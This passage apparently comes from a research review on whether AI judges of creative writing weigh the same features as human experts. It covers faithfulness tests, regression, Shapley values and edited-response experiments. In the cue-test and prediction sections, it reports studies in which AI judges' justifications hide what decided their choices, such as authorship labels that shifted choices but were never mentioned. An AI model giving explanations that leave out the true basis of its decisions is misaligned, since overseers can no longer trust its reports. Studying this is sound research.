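The models barely mentioned quality in their reasoning about sketches, but this may just reflect their instructions. The prompt for sketches included an instruction to focus on the originality of the idea and not on artistic quality, while the prompt for images didn't. The scores may not have followed this instruction. All six models rated the sketches well below the human average, and Orwig and Beaty suspect that they penalized simple drawings anyway. If so, the reasoning left out a feature that lowered the scores. But the models may also have just used the scale more harshly.

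Orwig and Beaty also found that the models tended to rate images lower than people did when a larger share of the models' reasoning was about originality. They tended to rate images higher than people did when more of the reasoning was about quality, especially for the polished AI-generated images. The categories didn't separate praise from criticism, so a sentence calling an image a cliché and one calling it unprecedented both counted as originality. The models might judge originality strictly and reward polish readily, but it may also be that a model wrote more about originality when it judged an image trite.

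To check whether the reasoning was connected to the ratings, a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, guessed each rating from the reasoning alone, with all digits removed. Its guesses correlated at .82 with the actual ratings. This shows that the reasoning is consistent with the ratings, but not that it produced them. Orwig and Beaty argue that the guesses would have been uncorrelated with the ratings if the reasoning had been rationalization, but reasoning written to defend a 2 would also be full of criticism, and a reader could easily infer the 2 from it. The prompt for sketches also gave every number a verbal label, such as "slightly creative", which removing digits would leave in place.

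The reasoning was often wrong about what a sketch depicted. The models identified the object at least partly correctly in 65% of cases, excluding 82 drawings that people couldn't agree on. Yet their ratings correlated with people's almost as well when they got the object wrong (.43) as when they got it right (.49). The ratings therefore seem to have depended less on the object named in the reasoning than on other properties of the drawing, possibly including how much was drawn.

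### Comparing passages that experts and models mark

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, compared experts and models phrase by phrase. They recruited 26 professional writers as experts, either through leading creative writing programs or from published authors with a master's degree in writing or literature. The writers read passages of about 400 words, half from *New Yorker* fiction and half by two open language models, OLMo and OLMo-2.

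The researchers split each passage at its punctuation into short expressions and highlighted about half, choosing those with unusual word sequences. Usually three writers judged whether each highlighted expression made sense by itself, fit its context and was novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria, and the writers had to justify every judgment of novelty. One writer picked out "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" for its vivid, bodily metaphor, although its word sequences are common.

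Rare wording was a poor guide to what the writers valued. Among the quarter of expressions with the rarest word sequences, about 91% of the ratings were "not creative". This is a problem for formulas such as the Creativity Index, which reward rare wording.

Saakyan and colleagues then gave models nearly the same instructions and had them find every novel expression in a passage. A model's choice counted as a match if it contained a writer's expression, was contained in one, or was at least 90% identical to one. Precision (*P*) is the share of the model's choices that matched, and recall (*R*) is the share of the writers' expressions that the model found. The score combines them:

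F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

GPT-5 scored about 41 out of 100 after seeing some examples, compared with 9.6 for random choices. The other leading models from 2025 scored about the same. All of them did much worse at finding expressions that didn't fit their context, scoring below 20. GPT-5 scored 13.5, and random choices scored 2.3.

These scores look low, but the writers disagreed with one another too. Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of .78 for novelty and .72 for fit, calculated as if "yes" and "no" were equally likely by chance. But the writers called only 7% of expressions novel. If they had marked 7% at random, they would have agreed on .07² + .93² = 87% of expressions, which gives a kappa of .74. For fit, where they objected to 8%, random marking would give .71. So the writers agreed only slightly more than chance about which expressions were novel or out of place.

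This limits how well any single judge could do. Between them, the writers marked about 21% of the highlighted expressions as novel. Another writer who marked 7% would find at most a third of those, and couldn't score much above 50 even if every mark matched, so GPT-5's score of 41 is respectable.

The models' low scores for spotting poor fit may also be partly due to the study's design. The writers could object only to expressions in the highlighted half of a passage, while the models searched the whole passage, so a model would lose points for finding a real flaw in the other half.

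The scoring also ignored the justifications, so a model and an expert could mark the same passage for different reasons. But the models' marks did partly predict which writing experts preferred. In 450 comparisons between a trained writer's and a model's imitations of a famous author, expert readers tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 had marked more novelty per word. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with 1.88 times the odds of being preferred. The expressions that GPT-5 marked as not fitting didn't predict the experts' preferences, although they did predict those of ordinary users in a separate set of comparisons.

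### The same verdict for different reasons

Judges can also agree on a verdict but give quite different reasons for it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured this by splitting the reasons people gave for preferring one response into separate points. An AI judge then listed its own five main reasons before choosing, and another model matched them to the human points, using each reason only once. The score is the share of human points that were matched.

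In one case, someone had asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human reviewer preferred the second set of ads and made four points, including that the first set left out the product's name and exceeded the character limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second set, but its reasons were the emojis and clear labels, which matched none of the reviewer's four points. The larger o3 also chose the second set, and its reasons matched three of the four.

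The best of the 19 models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, covered only about 40% of the human points. The models ranked in a similar order on a separate set of 207 creative-writing comparisons (ρ = .85), where Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first. Two people's lists might not match much better, given how differently the professional writers marked the same passages.

Wang and colleagues also trained models as judges. Rewarding a model only for reaching the human verdict lowered the share of human reasons it covered on the creative-writing set from 24% to 17%. Rewarding it for both the verdict and the reasons raised that share slightly, to 25%. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. A judge can therefore learn to give the reasons an expert would give without basing its verdict on them.

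### A perfect match with the wrong basis

An AI judge's stated reason is faithful if it describes what actually determined the score, whether or not an expert would give the same reason.

Suppose an expert and an AI judge both read a 20-word version of the lock-screen flashcards idea. Both give it a 4 and write "clever use of a familiar tool in an unexpected place". Both also mark the words "lock screen". But the AI judge's score depends only on length:

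score = 2 + (number of words ÷ 10)

A researcher who compared scores, reasons or marked passages would find perfect agreement. New versions of the answer reveal the difference.

| Version of the answer | Words | Expert's score | AI judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-screen flashcards | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| The same idea, stated briefly | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| The same idea, padded | 30 | 4 | 5 |
| Ordinary flashcards in a box | 20 | 2 | 4 |

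A researcher can expose the false reason in several ways. One is to insert a cue that changes the score, here ten words of padding, and check whether the new reason mentions it. Another is to remove the feature that the reason names. Replacing the lock screen with a box removes the unexpected place, but the AI judge still gives a 4. A third is to show the original reason to a reader and ask them to predict scores. A reader who believed the reason would expect the short and padded versions to get a 4 and the box version to get less, and would be wrong about all three.

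### Inserting a cue

Cue tests have produced the most direct evidence about AI judges of creative writing. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two stories and justify the choice. They added invented labels for who had written each story, or when. GPT-4o chose the first story in 78% of pairs when it was labelled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model. Swapping the labels lowered that figure by 16 percentage points, to 62%. Neither model ever mentioned the labels in its justifications, which cited qualities such as clarity and fluency instead.

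A larger version, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 pairs from the same collection of creative writing. Labels about the author or date shifted about 23% of choices on average, while about 2% of justifications mentioned them. A faithful judge would have to mention a label only when it made a difference, so the 2% should be compared with 23%, not 100%, but the gap is still large. In an extreme case, the supposed date of a story shifted 71% of Claude 3 Haiku's choices, and none of its justifications mentioned the date.

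The opposite error occurred on factual questions, where the author's supposed ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's justifications but the label hardly affected the model's choices.

The judges in these experiments had to choose the better story, not the more creative one. The labels were also separate from the text, and a model may be less likely to report that an author's education influenced its choice than that an ornate style did. So the results show that a judge's justification can leave out what decided its choice, but not how often this happens when the deciding factor is part of the story itself.

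Reasoning written before the answer tends to reveal more than the final answer does, at least outside creativity. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and tested 12 openly available reasoning models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier research he cites found lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the final answer may miss most acknowledgments. The exact rates are uncertain because different ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

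In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that misleading labels on summaries shifted both the judges' verdicts and their explanations. To try to make the explanations more faithful, they had the judge write notes on each criterion with quoted evidence, locked the notes, and had it score the summaries from the notes alone. This made the judge much less sensitive to the labels. The same procedure might help with stories, but a judge could still pick quotations to suit a preference it already had.

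### Removing a feature and predicting new scores

The most direct way to check a reason is to remove the feature it names and run the model again several times, since its output can vary from run to run. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) generated 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as effective only if it changed how often the behavior being studied occurred by at least 50 percentage points. In one case, a model had turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. An AI investigator traced this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the story stayed a comedy when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted". But they warn that many of the investigator's explanations were probably partly wrong, even when they were compelling. The models in this study were writing and answering questions, not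 judging creativity.

The prediction test covers many possible changes at once. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used it on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other models then predicted its decision on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

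gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain would be .05 ÷ .20 = 25%.

The actual gains were between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one from a different model that had made the same decision, so the explanations contained more than a plausible guess. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

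None of this evidence comes from creativity scores, and the method would be harder to apply to them. Each of Mayne and colleagues' cases had a short list of features, and the new case differed from the original in at most two. A story has no such list, and a reader might predict its score well by judging the story without using the explanation. A fair test would need pairs of responses for which the stated reason and a rival feature predict different scores, such as a brief version and a padded version of the same idea.

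## Predicting scores from measurable features of the text

Policy capturing, the method that goes with the lens model, uses a judge's scores, rather than the judge's own explanation, to estimate how much weight the judge gives each feature. At least two recent studies have tried this on short stories rated by both people and language models.

### The procedure

The researcher first chooses features, ideally before looking at the scores, because a feature chosen for its correlation with them will look more important than it is. A program then measures each feature in each text. Counting different words is easy, but measuring "surprise" requires a formula that is only a proxy for it.

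Next, the researcher standardizes the features and fits one regression to the experts' scores and another to the AI judge's scores for the same texts. Comparing the two lists of weights by eye can mislead. If a feature's weight is statistically significant for one judge and not for the other, the two weights may still be too close to tell apart. A third regression avoids this problem by predicting the difference between the two scores. With ordinary regression and the same features throughout,

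weight on the difference = AI judge's weight − expert's weight.

For the two judges with swapped weights in the earlier example, the difference is (0.1D + 0.9L) − (0.9D + 0.1L) = 0.8L − 0.8D. With real data, the third regression also gives a margin of error for each of these differences.

The last step is to check how well each regression predicts scores for texts it was not fitted on. If the predictions are poor, the weights describe only a small part of how the judge scores.

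### Three groups of judges

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) collected stories from 60 people and 60 language models for *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*. Each person and model wrote a story of up to five sentences for each of four sets of cue words, such as "stamp, letter, send". The researchers asked them to avoid the obvious plot, then removed stories that were too short or too long, which left 431.

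The two experts were graduate psychology students with creative writing experience, and they rated all 431 stories. The non-experts were 96 people from Prolific, who rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings per story. The AI judges were Claude, Gemini and GPT-4, in versions that newer models have since replaced. The researchers averaged the three models' scores.

They used six features to predict creativity ratings:

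- Semantic diversity is the average distance between a story and all the other stories for the same cue words, measured with vectors that represent whole texts.
- Lexical diversity is the number of different word sequences in a story divided by the total number, for sequences of one to five words.
- Novelty is the gap between how far apart a story's content words are in meaning and how far apart they are across all the stories.
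- Surprise is how much the spread of word meanings changes from one sentence to the next.
- Syntactic complexity is the average depth of the sentences' grammar trees.
- Lexical complexity is the number of different words.

The table gives the weights. An asterisk marks those that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

| Feature | Experts | Non-experts | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | .56* | −.32* | −.58* |
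| Lexical diversity | .09* | .01 | .05 |
| Novelty | −.03 | −.20* | −.21* |
| Surprise | .09* | −.08 | −.08* |
| Syntactic complexity | −.04 | about 0 | −.06 |
| Lexical complexity | .03 | .37* | .42* |

The experts gave higher scores to stories that differed from the rest, and their scores barely depended on the number of different words. The AI judges' scores rose with the number of different words and fell with semantic diversity, novelty and surprise. The non-experts' weights followed the same pattern as the AI judges', although their weight on surprise could easily be due to chance. If each column of weights is treated as a vector, the AI judges' column has a cosine similarity of .97 with the non-experts' and −.70 with the experts'.

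The features measure less than their names suggest. "Lexical complexity" is close to a measure of length. The novelty formula ignores the direction of the gap, so a story whose words are unusually similar in meaning also counts as novel. The surprise formula would give a score of zero to a sentence about a wedding followed by one about a murder if the words within each sentence were equally spread out in meaning. The negative weights therefore don't show that the AI judges disliked surprising stories. When Ismayilzada and colleagues asked the same models to rate surprise directly, the models' surprise and creativity ratings correlated at more than .9.

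### Human and AI stories in one pool

A more serious problem is that the regressions pooled human and AI stories without including authorship as a predictor. On a 5-point scale, the experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher on average, while the non-experts and the AI judges rated the AI stories higher, by 1.19 and 1.85 points respectively. Based on the reported test statistics, authorship alone accounts for about 47% of the variation in the experts' scores, 38% in the non-experts' and 66% in the AI judges'.

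The human and AI stories also differed on most of the six features. The AI stories were longer, more alike, and scored lower on novelty and surprise. Any feature that separates the two kinds of story will tend to predict the experts' and AI judges' scores with opposite signs, whether or not either group relied on it.

Suppose that AI authorship and semantic diversity correlate at −.7, which is an invented figure. Authorship correlates with the experts' scores at about −.68 and with the AI judges' at about .81. Even if semantic diversity had no effect on how anyone ranked two human stories or two AI stories, it would correlate with the experts' scores at

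−.7 × −.68 = .48

and with the AI judges' scores at

−.7 × .81 = −.57.

The reported weights, .56 and −.58, are not far from this. (They also hold five other features constant, so the comparison is rough.)

The experts preferred the human stories, while the models preferred the AI ones. The experts were not told who had written each story, so something in the texts must have led to the disagreement, but it could be almost anything that distinguishes human stories from AI ones. For example, the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, while the most repeated five-word phrases in the human stories appeared twice. The experts also had to guess whether a person or a model had written each story, and they were right 94% of the time. They may have marked a story down because they recognized it as AI writing.

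The judges may also have weighted semantic diversity differently because they had seen different numbers of stories. Each expert read all 431 and could notice the repetition, while each non-expert rated about 14. Semantic diversity is defined by comparing a story with the others, which a model that scores one story at a time can't do. An expert given only 14 stories might have put less weight on semantic diversity.

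Adding authorship to the regressions, or fitting human and AI stories separately, would show how much of the contrast remains. A second group of researchers avoided the problem by using a corpus written entirely by people, but they didn't report regression weights.

### Shapley values

A regression weight is easy to interpret because it is the same for every text. Many prediction algorithms don't have such weights. XGBoost, for example, adds up hundreds of small decision trees, and the effect of length in one tree may depend on rarity. Researchers often summarize such models with Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here they give each feature a share of the difference between the prediction for one text and the average prediction.

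The value for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here, n is the number of features, S is any set of features that doesn't include *i*, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the score the model predicts when given only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when the model is also given feature *i*. The first bracket makes the result an average over every order in which the features could be added.

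Suppose a model predicts an originality score of 3.0 for an answer without using its length or the rarity of its idea. The prediction is 3.6 with length alone, 3.2 with rarity alone, and 4.0 with both.

| Order | Credit to length | Credit to rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Length first | 3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6 | 4.0 − 3.6 = 0.4 |
| Rarity first | 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8 | 3.2 − 3.0 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The two Shapley values add up to 1.0, the rise from 3.0 to 4.0. With 14 features there are 16,384 possible sets, so researchers use software called SHAP, which computes the values without evaluating every set.

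To rank features over a whole dataset, researchers usually average the sizes of the Shapley values and ignore their signs. This can hide cases where experts and AI judges respond to the same feature in opposite ways. For the story regressions above, a chart of these averages would almost certainly rank semantic diversity first for both groups, even though greater diversity predicted higher scores from the experts and lower scores from the models. A fair comparison needs a second chart showing the direction of each effect.

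### Word networks and emotions

*Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts* (Haim, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) used stories that 153 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk had written for an earlier project. The stories were four to six sentences long, again with three cue words. Four people had rated the stories from 1 to 5, and the analysis used the 997 that all four had rated. Nothing in the paper indicates that these raters had training in writing, so they don't count as experts here.

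The AI judges were GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now obsolete. Each rated every story four times. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the human ratings at .40, and Sonnet's at only .16, although Sonnet was more than two years newer.

To measure the stories, the researchers turned each one into a network. Two content words are linked if they are close together in the grammar of a sentence, even if many other words separate them on the page. In "Peter, despite his lactose intolerance and the high cost of milk-based products, loves cheese", for example, "Peter" is linked to "loves". Five features describe the network:

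- the average number of steps between two words (path length)
- the longest such distance (diameter)
- how often a word's neighbors are also linked to each other (clustering)
- how many links the words have (degree centrality)
- the size of the largest group of connected words.

Another eight features each measure one emotion, such as joy, fear or trust, by comparing how often words for that emotion appear with how often they would appear by chance. The last feature is the word count.

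Haim and colleagues then trained XGBoost to predict whether a rating was low, medium or high, and used Shapley values to rank the features. They also had each AI judge write 1,071 stories and rate them.

| Judge | Stories | Leading features |
|---|---|---|
| Four people | Human | Word count, size of the largest connected group, path length, clustering |
| GPT-3.5 | Human | Path length, clustering, size of the largest connected group, degree centrality |
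| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Human | Joy, clustering, anger |
| GPT-3.5 | Its own | Joy, anger, anticipation, trust |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Its own | Joy, clustering, degree centrality |

Word count was the strongest predictor of the human raters' scores, even though they had been told to try not to focus on length. They may have been unable to follow the instruction, or the longer stories may have been better. Otherwise, the features that best predicted scores on the human-written stories were similar for the human raters and GPT-3.5, while Sonnet's scores seemed to depend more on emotion. Haim and colleagues conclude that Sonnet uses a different combination of features from people, and that GPT-3.5's ratings shift toward emotion when it rates its own stories.

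These conclusions depend on how well XGBoost learned each judge's scoring. Its reported accuracy ranged from .617 for the human raters to .996 for Sonnet rating its own stories, and the higher figures are almost certainly inflated.

### How one story can be in both training and test data

Haim and colleagues tested accuracy with fourfold cross-validation. They divided the data into four parts, trained the algorithm on three and had it predict the fourth, repeating this until every part had been predicted. This works if the test data are new to the algorithm. But the researchers treated each story's four ratings as separate rows with identical features, and they don't report keeping those rows in the same part.

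If the rows were assigned to the four parts at random, the chance that the other three rows for the same story all landed in the same part as a given row was (¼)³, or 1 in 64. For the other 98% of rows, the training data would have included the same story with another of its ratings. The algorithm could then predict ratings well by recognizing the story and repeating that rating, without learning what makes a story score highly.

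The results look as if this happened. The table compares XGBoost with logistic regression, a simple linear method that can't easily memorize individual stories. The third column is an estimate of how often always guessing the most common class would be right, based on the paper's counts of correct predictions.

| Judge | Stories | Always guessing the most common class | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
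|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | Human | .36 | .492 | .617 |
| GPT-3.5 | Human | .54 | .543 | .716 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Human | .57 | .602 | .915 |
| GPT-3.5 | Its own | .74 | .741 | .752 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Its own | .86 | .857 | .996 |

For Sonnet's ratings of the human stories, logistic regression barely beat guessing, while XGBoost was right more than nine times out of ten. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the ratings of the most similar stories in its training data, reached .861. If a test story is also in the training data, this classifier can match the story to itself and copy the ratings it received there.

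Memorizing ratings also helps prediction more when repeated ratings of the same story agree. The four people often disagreed, so one person's rating of a story was a poor guide to another's. XGBoost's advantage over logistic regression on the human-written stories was smallest for the people's ratings and largest for Sonnet's, as one would expect if XGBoost was memorizing ratings.

A later study of the same stories makes it unlikely that decision trees did better because they found complicated patterns that a linear method misses. *How to predict creativity ratings from written narratives* (Passaro, Haim and Stella, 2026) averaged the four human ratings, so that each story had only one row. With the study's best type of network, ten algorithms' predictions had an average rank correlation of .64 with the human ratings. The best of the ten, a tree-based method similar to XGBoost, reached .66,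 and linear regression was only slightly worse than the leading methods.

The inflated accuracies also cast doubt on the feature rankings. An algorithm that recognizes individual stories relies on features that distinguish them, such as path length or a joy score, whose values differ slightly in almost every story. Such a feature can get a large Shapley value even if it did not influence the judge. Sonnet's leading features may rank highly partly because they identify stories well.

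For GPT-3.5's own stories, XGBoost's accuracy of .752 was hardly better than the .74 from guessing, so the emotional features at the top of the ranking explained almost nothing about the ratings. The AI stories also had no human ratings for comparison.

Haim and colleagues say they were trying to describe this dataset, not predict ratings of new stories. But a description of what a judge responds to also has to hold for stories the algorithm hasn't seen; otherwise it only records the scores. Keeping each story within one of the four parts would fix the problem, and the data are public.

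### What the human raters rewarded

Passaro and colleagues' figures for human ratings are more reliable because they don't have the duplicate-row problem. Network features alone predicted the average human rating with a rank correlation of .63, compared with .38 for emotions alone and .64 for both sets together. Predictions were higher for stories with more words in the network and fewer links relative to the number of words. Words associated with trust lowered the prediction, while words associated with fear or surprise raised it.

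The number of words in the network is the number of different content words, typically about 25. This is nearly the same as the "lexical complexity" that had almost no weight for the experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study and a large weight for the AI judges. So human ratings did rise with the number of different words when all the stories were by people. This contrast could be because the raters were different and may have had less training than the experts, or because Ismayilzada and colleagues' pool included AI stories, which were wordy and which the experts disliked. It would be premature to say that length affects only the AI judges' ratings until someone fits the same features to experts' ratings of human stories alone.

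Passaro and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each of the four raters. More words raised the predicted score for all four, and denser links tended to lower it. Emotions mattered for three raters, but the six most influential features for the fourth, rater J, were all properties of the network, a difference that averaging the four raters would hide.

### Limits of regression evidence

When features are correlated, the sign of a feature's weight can depend on which other features are in the model. For example, more links lowered the predicted score for rater J but slightly raised it for two other raters. J's negative weight probably doesn't mean that J disliked links. Longer stories have both more words and more links, so once the model accounts for the number of words, extra links only mean a denser network.

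Shapley values don't solve this problem, and they can make two judges look more alike than they are. To work out a prediction from rarity alone, the software has to fill in a value for length, either the average length or the length expected for an answer of that rarity. The two choices give different results when the features are correlated.

Take the expert from the earlier example, whose score is 0.9 × rarity + 0.1 × detail, and an answer that is one standard deviation above average on both. If the software fills in averages, rarity gets a Shapley value of .90 and detail gets .10. Suppose instead that it fills in expected values, and that the features correlate at .8. Detail alone then predicts 0.1 + 0.9 × .8 = .82, rarity alone predicts 0.9 + 0.1 × .8 = .98, and both together predict 1. The Shapley values are

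detail = [.82 + (1 − .98)] ÷ 2 = .42

rarity = [.98 + (1 − .82)] ÷ 2 = .58.

For the AI judge with the opposite weights, the values are .58 for detail and .42 for rarity. The two profiles look almost the same, even though one judge weights rarity nine times as heavily as detail and the other does the reverse. Neither way of filling in the missing feature is wrong, but only the first recovers the weights in the formula.

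Regression also can't estimate the effect of a feature that nobody measured. All four human raters gave a 5 to a story about an unhappy couple on a cruise, in which the husband finds a gun in his wife's luggage and is delighted, because he had been planning to kill her too. GPT-3.5's average rating for it was 2, and Sonnet's was 4. The twist makes the story work, and none of the 14 features measures it. If people rate stories with twists higher and a model doesn't, the regression will miss the difference or attribute it to a feature that often accompanies twists, such as words for fear.

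A fitted model also only approximates the judge. Several models can predict the same scores about equally well but rank the features differently. In Passaro and colleagues' study, the best models for two of the raters were linear and the best for the other two were tree-based, so some of the apparent differences between raters may come from the algorithms. More accurate predictions on new texts leave less room for this kind of error but don't rule it out. In the example, a model that used only detail would make predictions that correlate at about .84 with the scores of the expert, who hardly cares about detail.

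### Discovering features from the data

Researchers can partly avoid the problem of unmeasured features by letting an algorithm propose features to measure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a three-step method called HypotheSAEs. It takes texts that each have a number attached, such as headlines with their click counts, and produces plain-English guesses about what predicts the number.

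1. An existing language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A sparse autoencoder then re-expresses the embedding using a large set of units, only a few of which are active for any one text. Ideally, each unit corresponds to one recognizable concept.
2. A statistical model selects the units that best predict the number. A common choice is the lasso, a form of regression that sets most of the weights to exactly zero.
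3. A language model reads texts that strongly activate a selected unit alongside texts that don't activate it at all, and describes the difference in a short phrase.

The embeddings describe the texts and don't come from the AI judge, so the method works even if a researcher sees only the judge's scores.

In news headlines, the method linked mentions of being surprised or shocked to higher engagement. In restaurant reviews, it linked mentions of food safety problems to lower ratings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports that the method's F1 scores were at least .06 higher than those of competing methods on artificial datasets where the researchers knew the right answers.

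Applied to creativity, the method would predict the expert's score or the AI judge's. It might find features that no theory of creativity would have suggested. For example, Haim and colleagues noticed that many of the AI-written stories opened with a phrase like "In a quaint village". Researchers could use a unit that responds to such openings to check whether they raise the AI judge's scores and lower the expert's.

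Running the method separately for each judge could be misleading, though. When two units are strongly correlated, the lasso may keep either one, so two judges with the same preferences could get different lists. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) notes that lasso-type weights are biased and change with the number of features in the model. It therefore fits the model several times with different numbers of features and ranks each feature by its median position. The method could also predict the difference between the two judges' scores, as in the third regression described earlier, so that it searches only for features they weigh differently.

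*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds variables chosen by the researcher to the selection step, so that it can also account for known differences between texts. If one of those variables were authorship (human or AI), the method would look for features that predict scores among stories by the same kind of author. The regressions that pooled human and AI stories couldn't do this.

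The features that predict people's preferences can depend on who is judging. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a related method, sparse autoencoders, to study datasets in which people had chosen between two responses. Reddit users preferred jokes and informal language, while the annotators of two other datasets tended to reject them. On another dataset, giving each annotator their own weights improved predictions of their choices. The same approach could show whether two experts disagree because one rewards humor and the other penalizes it, if each had rated enough texts.

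Other methods don't use an autoencoder. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues (2025) summarize a set of human choices as a short list of written principles, which a researcher could compare with a list extracted from an AI judge's choices. Spangher and colleagues similarly had programs propose written criteria until new ones stopped helping.

When features are discovered automatically, the description of a unit may be wrong. Researchers often check it by giving a language model only the description and asking it to predict where the unit will be active. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains how the correlation between predicted and actual activity measures the description's accuracy. Even accurately described units may match the scores by chance. By Dawes's rule of thumb, Ismayilzada and colleagues' 431 stories are enough to estimate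 weights for about 20 to 30 features, and a search through hundreds or thousands of units will turn up some chance matches. Researchers therefore need to test the selected features on new stories that both the experts and the AI judge have rated.

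## Changing a response and watching the score

The most direct test of whether a judge relies on a feature is to change that feature and ask for a new score. A regression has to separate the effects of length and rarity using the answers people happened to write, and the longer answers may also contain the rarer ideas. An editor can vary the two separately by padding a common idea or shortening a rare one. In the earlier example of two judges with swapped weights, the expert's scores correlate at .84 with the amount of detail, but an edit that added one standard deviation of detail and changed nothing else would raise them by only 0.1 points.

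### The average difference between paired versions

The effect of a feature is the average difference in score between two versions of the same response, one with the feature and one without it:

effect = (1 ÷ n) × Σ [score with the feature − score without it]

Here n is the number of pairs. Statisticians call this quantity the average treatment effect. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition to study reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training.

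Suppose five people suggest uses for a brick, three in detail and two tersely. An editor writes a terse version of each detailed answer and a detailed version of each terse one. A human expert and an AI judge then score all ten answers. The scores in this example are invented.

| Idea | Original version | Expert: terse | Expert: detailed | AI judge: terse | AI judge: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
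| Grind into pigment | Detailed | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat it to warm a bed | Detailed | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Steady a loudspeaker | Detailed | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Doorstop | Terse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Build a wall | Terse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Adding detail raises the AI judge's score in every pair, by an average of 1.2 points, but raises the expert's score in only one pair, for an average of 0.2. The scores on the five original answers don't show this difference. They correlate at .89, and both judges give the detailed originals an average of 4.0 and the terse ones 1.5. The expert prefers the detailed originals almost entirely because their ideas are better.

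The two effects differ by 1.0 point, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9, so five pairs are barely enough to tell these judges apart, even though the gap is large.

Cutting detail can also have a different effect from adding it. In the example, the effect of detail on the AI judge's score is 1.3 points for the three ideas that started out detailed and 1.0 for the two that started out terse. Reber and colleagues recommend deciding which effect matters before averaging the two. Someone worried about students padding their answers would want the effect of adding detail.

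### Rewording answers from language models

In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban reworded AI answers to test why automatic scorers give them such high originality scores. They collected answers to a modified alternative uses task from seven language models and 30 people, then "humanized" the models' answers by making them less wordy while keeping the core ideas. They scored all the answers, including the reworded ones, with two trained scorers, OCSAI and CLAUS, and two tools that measure semantic distance.

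The table gives the median differences between the AI and human answers as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison with human answers | AI answers as written | AI answers reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Higher originality | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| Lower variability | 0.85 | 0.57 |

If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a random AI score is higher than a random human one about 85% of the time before rewording and 71% after. Wording therefore seems to account for a little under half of the AI answers' advantage in originality. The rest could come from better ideas or from traces of AI style that survived the rewording. The reworded answers were also somewhat more varied, so some of the apparent similarity among AI ideas came from similar phrasing.

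The four methods could differ greatly in ways the medians don't show. Beaty and Johnson found that semantic distance responds to extra words partly because of how the program combines their vectors. OCSAI and CLAUS may have learned to reward length from their human raters. All the scorers were automatic, so these results don't show whether human raters would also have given the shorter versions lower scores.

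Domanti and colleagues made a more drastic edit, cutting each of 4,813 answers to its core idea. The answers were uses for a shoe or a fork, from 81 psychology students and 81 separate chats with ChatGPT-4o. For each scorer, they divided the students into a more creative and a less creative half. The table shows mean originality before and after the edit.

| Scorer | ChatGPT-4o's answers | Less creative students | More creative students |
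|---|---|---|---|
| OCSAI | 2.87 → 2.77 | 2.62 → 2.46 | 2.70 → 2.80 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 → 3.02 | 2.96 → 2.95 | 3.09 → 3.10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.49 → 2.06 | 2.37 → 2.04 | 3.07 → 2.78 |

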